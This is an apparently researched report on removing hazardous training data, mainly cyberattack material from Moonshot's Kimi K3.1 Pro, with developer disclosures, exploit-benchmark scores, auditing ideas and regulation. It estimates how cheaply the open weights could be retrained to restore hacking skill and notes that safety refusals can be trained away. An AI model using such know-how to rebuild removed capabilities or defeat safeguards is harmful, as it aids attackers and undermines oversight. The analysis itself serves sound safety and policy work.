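Ball and Hackemann recommend opening training data and methods at least to independent auditors, and preserving competition between models so that users have alternatives. Developers have a security reason to keep their exact classifier private, but they could publish their definition of a hazard and let auditors read a random sample of what the filter removed. If auditors read 3,000 removed documents and found no political ones, they could be 95% confident that such documents made up no more than 0.1% of the removals. At the earlier estimate of $4 per document, the audit would cost $12,000.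 A censor would refuse such an audit, so Ball and Hackemann also want standard tests that let outsiders detect missing information without the developer's cooperation.

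## What do AI developers do, and what do they disclose?

Outsiders can judge a developer's labeling only from what the developer publishes. Several companies report filtering hazardous text out of their training data, but hardly any give figures on how well their filters work. Moonshot, a Chinese company, gives the most informative account. It released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material on cyberattacks from part of the model's training.

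### What developers report

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially biology with possible uses in weapons. It reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Reusing them saves work, but they may be less accurate on newer text, and the card includes no test of their accuracy.

Other companies describe their filters more vaguely. Google's model card for Gemma 3 (2025) mentions removing child sexual abuse material, some personal data, and content that breaks the company's safety policies. Meta's paper on Llama 3 (2024) describes removing whole websites that the company had ranked as harmful. Neither document mentions a separate filter for weapons knowledge.

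The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the AI company Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from Beam's pretraining corpus, and that it plans to add detection of individual harms. This suggests that Reflection did not use a classifier to filter the corpus for subjects like biological weapons.

Compute was probably not the obstacle. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so by the n ÷ 3N rule, running ModernBERT-Large over its whole corpus would have added about 0.6% to the pretraining compute.

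Reflection relied mainly on training Beam to refuse harmful requests. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of them, but anyone who downloads the model can train that behavior away. Reflection rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material threat compared with similar open-weight models. A developer can get that rating without filtering any training data if its rivals' models already contain as much hazardous knowledge.

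The table shows what each developer publishes alongside its description of the filter. The last row gives O'Brien and colleagues' research models for comparison.

| Model | What the developer filtered | Stage | Recall or threshold | Share removed | Unfiltered comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Cyberattacks | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes, on a private test |
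| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | Pretraining | No | No | No |
| Beam (Reflection) | Sexual content, personal data | Pretraining | No | No | No |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Child abuse material, personal data, unsafe content | Pretraining | No | No | No |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Harmful and adult websites, personal data | Pretraining | No | No | No |
| Research models | Biology relevant to weapons | Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |

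### What Moonshot removed, and when

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which the company released in July. So Moonshot didn't pretrain a new model on filtered data.

During this further training, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the improvement to security text in the mid-training data, which a model trains on between pretraining and the later stages, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

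AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) is less clear about the stage. It reports that the data came out of the "training corpus", which a reader could take to mean the pretraining corpus. But the new model presumably kept whatever its predecessor, Kimi K3, had learned about hacking in pretraining. It is also unclear whether Moonshot had filtered the pretraining data. NVIDIA's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the training data's size, collection method and labeling method as undisclosed.

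Moonshot began only after pretraining, which probably matters because Rathi and Radford's filter lost most of its effect when they started it partway through training.

### Reading the exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test that it has not published. The tasks involve real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. Antipov (2026) explains in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that the model gets the source code, the program itself and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. It has three attempts, with no strict limit on time or output length. The score is weak evidence of how often the model could break into an arbitrary program, since an attacker would usually have to find the flaw first.

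Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four of Moonshot's results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

At face value, removing the data prevented only a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2). This may understate the effect, because a model that has become less reliable can still succeed at least once in three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from 54% to 43%, compared with 13% for Kimi K3. By that measure, filtering prevented a little over a quarter of the improvement.

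The 9.5-point difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro could also be due to chance. The four scores equal 19, 18, 17 and 7 divided by 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the two versions differ by only two solved tasks. The test would need about a hundred tasks to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size. The improvement over Kimi K3 is large enough to be convincing even with 21 tasks.

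Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard becomes looser as closed models improve, and it doesn't establish how much hacking ability is safe to put in a model that anyone can download. On Moonshot's own test, removing the data moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it.

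### Tests by outsiders

An independent comparison put the two models in the opposite order. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On the company's index of cyber ability, K3.1 Pro scored 64%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57% and Kimi K3 41%. On another of its security tests, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from 58% for Kimi K3. These results confirm that the released K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than Kimi K3. They can't show what filtering achieved, because outsiders have no unfiltered version to test.

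Government testers examined Kimi K3 in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but did not run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

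Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which also required running arbitrary code, so the V8 tasks seem considerably harder. The V8 tasks would be a good test for K3.1 Pro, which is close to the ceiling on the easier ones.

The weights have been public since November 4, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers them for download under the company's own license. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much retraining it takes to restore the lost ability, but the model's size allows a rough estimate. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so training it on 305 million tokens, as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed and price behind the earlier $50 estimate, this would take 150 GPU-hours and cost $750.

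The real cost would be higher, because just holding the weights takes ten or more GPUs and few people know how to train a model of this size. But the data would be easier to find than in biology, because many exploits for old flaws are public. A program can also check whether a new exploit works, so an attacker could train the model by reinforcement learning without an expert to grade its attempts.

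### Should developers of closed models filter?

A company that keeps its weights private can screen every request and answer, so it has less need to filter its training data. Anthropic looked into filtering as protection against chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. Removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect, which is consistent with the 2.9-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured. Broader filtering had mixed results. The company expects an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that its models would become much less useful to scientists. It prefers classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, because it can update them whenever someone finds a new jailbreak.

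Anthropic reportedly filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards. The company could not establish that the finished model was below that threshold.

Search tools strengthen the argument against filtering. With web access, even a perfectly filtered model could look up what the filter had removed. The company would need to train the model not to do this, or monitor it, and a company with reliable monitoring might not need the filter.

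That conclusion depends on how reliable the monitoring is. If it misses one dangerous request in a hundred, and filtering makes the model useless for half of those, filtering halves the remaining risk. Filtering also helps if someone steals the weights, because the company can no longer monitor how the model is used.

Supporters of filtering object that Anthropic hasn't published enough for others to assess its decision. They want to know whether the company used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, and whether it replaced the discarded documents with harmless biology. It also matters whether Anthropic tested the models on exam questions or practical tasks, and how much the models forgot about related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter did little damage to general knowledge, but their model was far less capable than Claude, and a more capable model may be able to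 infer more of what the filter removed.

One proposal would reduce the conflict with science. The company would pretrain one model on filtered data, offer it to most users, and train a copy on the removed text for registered biologists. Anthropic objects to filtering partly because it produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities, so serving both groups would mean pretraining two models. Training a copy instead avoids most of the extra compute. If the filter removed 1% of the corpus, training on that text would add about 1% to the pretraining compute.

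The company would still have to repeat the later training for the second version, and that training is becoming expensive. Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours. Removable modules such as GRAM could avoid some of this duplication, but Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

The disagreement is largely about whether a filter of intermediate breadth can be useful. Anthropic says that narrow filters achieve little and broad ones remove too much science. O'Brien and colleagues found a filter between those extremes, but only for a small model. Experiments on models of several larger sizes could show whether such a filter still works as models improve, and large AI companies are best able to pay for those experiments.

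### Official guidance

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure. It mentions filtering text that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. It sets no standard for recall, and companies can choose other measures.

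Under the code, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning. This should favor filtering for open-weight models, because retraining easily removes refusals. Companies describe their safeguards in a report to the EU's AI Office, but the code calls for publishing only a summary, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing risk. Regulators may therefore learn much more about a filter than the public does.

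*Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, British guidance from 2023, recommends that developers audit their training data and consider removing material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities. The guidance is voluntary and sets no target for how accurately developers should identify that material.

AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. It could give Chinese companies another reason to weaken their models' hacking skills before release, though it is unclear whether the proposal would cover open weights.

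### What outsiders would need to know

K3.1 Pro still solves 81% of Moonshot's tasks, possibly because the filter missed a lot of security text. The model may instead rely on what Kimi K3 learned in pretraining, or on general skill at programming and debugging. Better labels for the later training data would help only in the first case. If the knowledge came from pretraining, Moonshot would have to filter the original corpus and train a new base model. If the ability comes from general programming skill, even perfect labels for security text would leave much of it in place.

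Moonshot could help outsiders distinguish these explanations by publishing its definition of security-related data, the share it removed from each stage, and the filter's recall. It should report recall separately for code, forum posts and technical papers, along with the number of passed documents that experts read to estimate it. Moonshot could do all this without publishing the classifier itself.

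For most other companies, the larger problem is the lack of a comparison with an unfiltered model. Without one, a low score on hazardous questions could mean that the filter worked or that the model was weak in that subject anyway. Pretraining a leading model twice would be too expensive, but a company could compare smaller models trained on filtered and unfiltered samples of the same data. It could also report how the filter affected neighboring subjects. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro kept its general coding ability, but it hasn't published coding scores for the unfiltered version.

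Retraining results matter most for open-weight models. A developer could report how much performance recovers after training on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens of hazardous text, and compare the results with the unfiltered model's performance. For a model like K3.1 Pro, the developer should also test reinforcement learning on security tasks, since that is one of the two sources of the ability the developer tried to remove.

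Some of these tests would be risky to publish in detail, and releasing the unfiltered version would defeat the purpose of filtering. Moonshot could instead give both versions to a government institute that already tests models for hacking ability. The institute could test both on tasks Moonshot had never used and publish the difference in their results.
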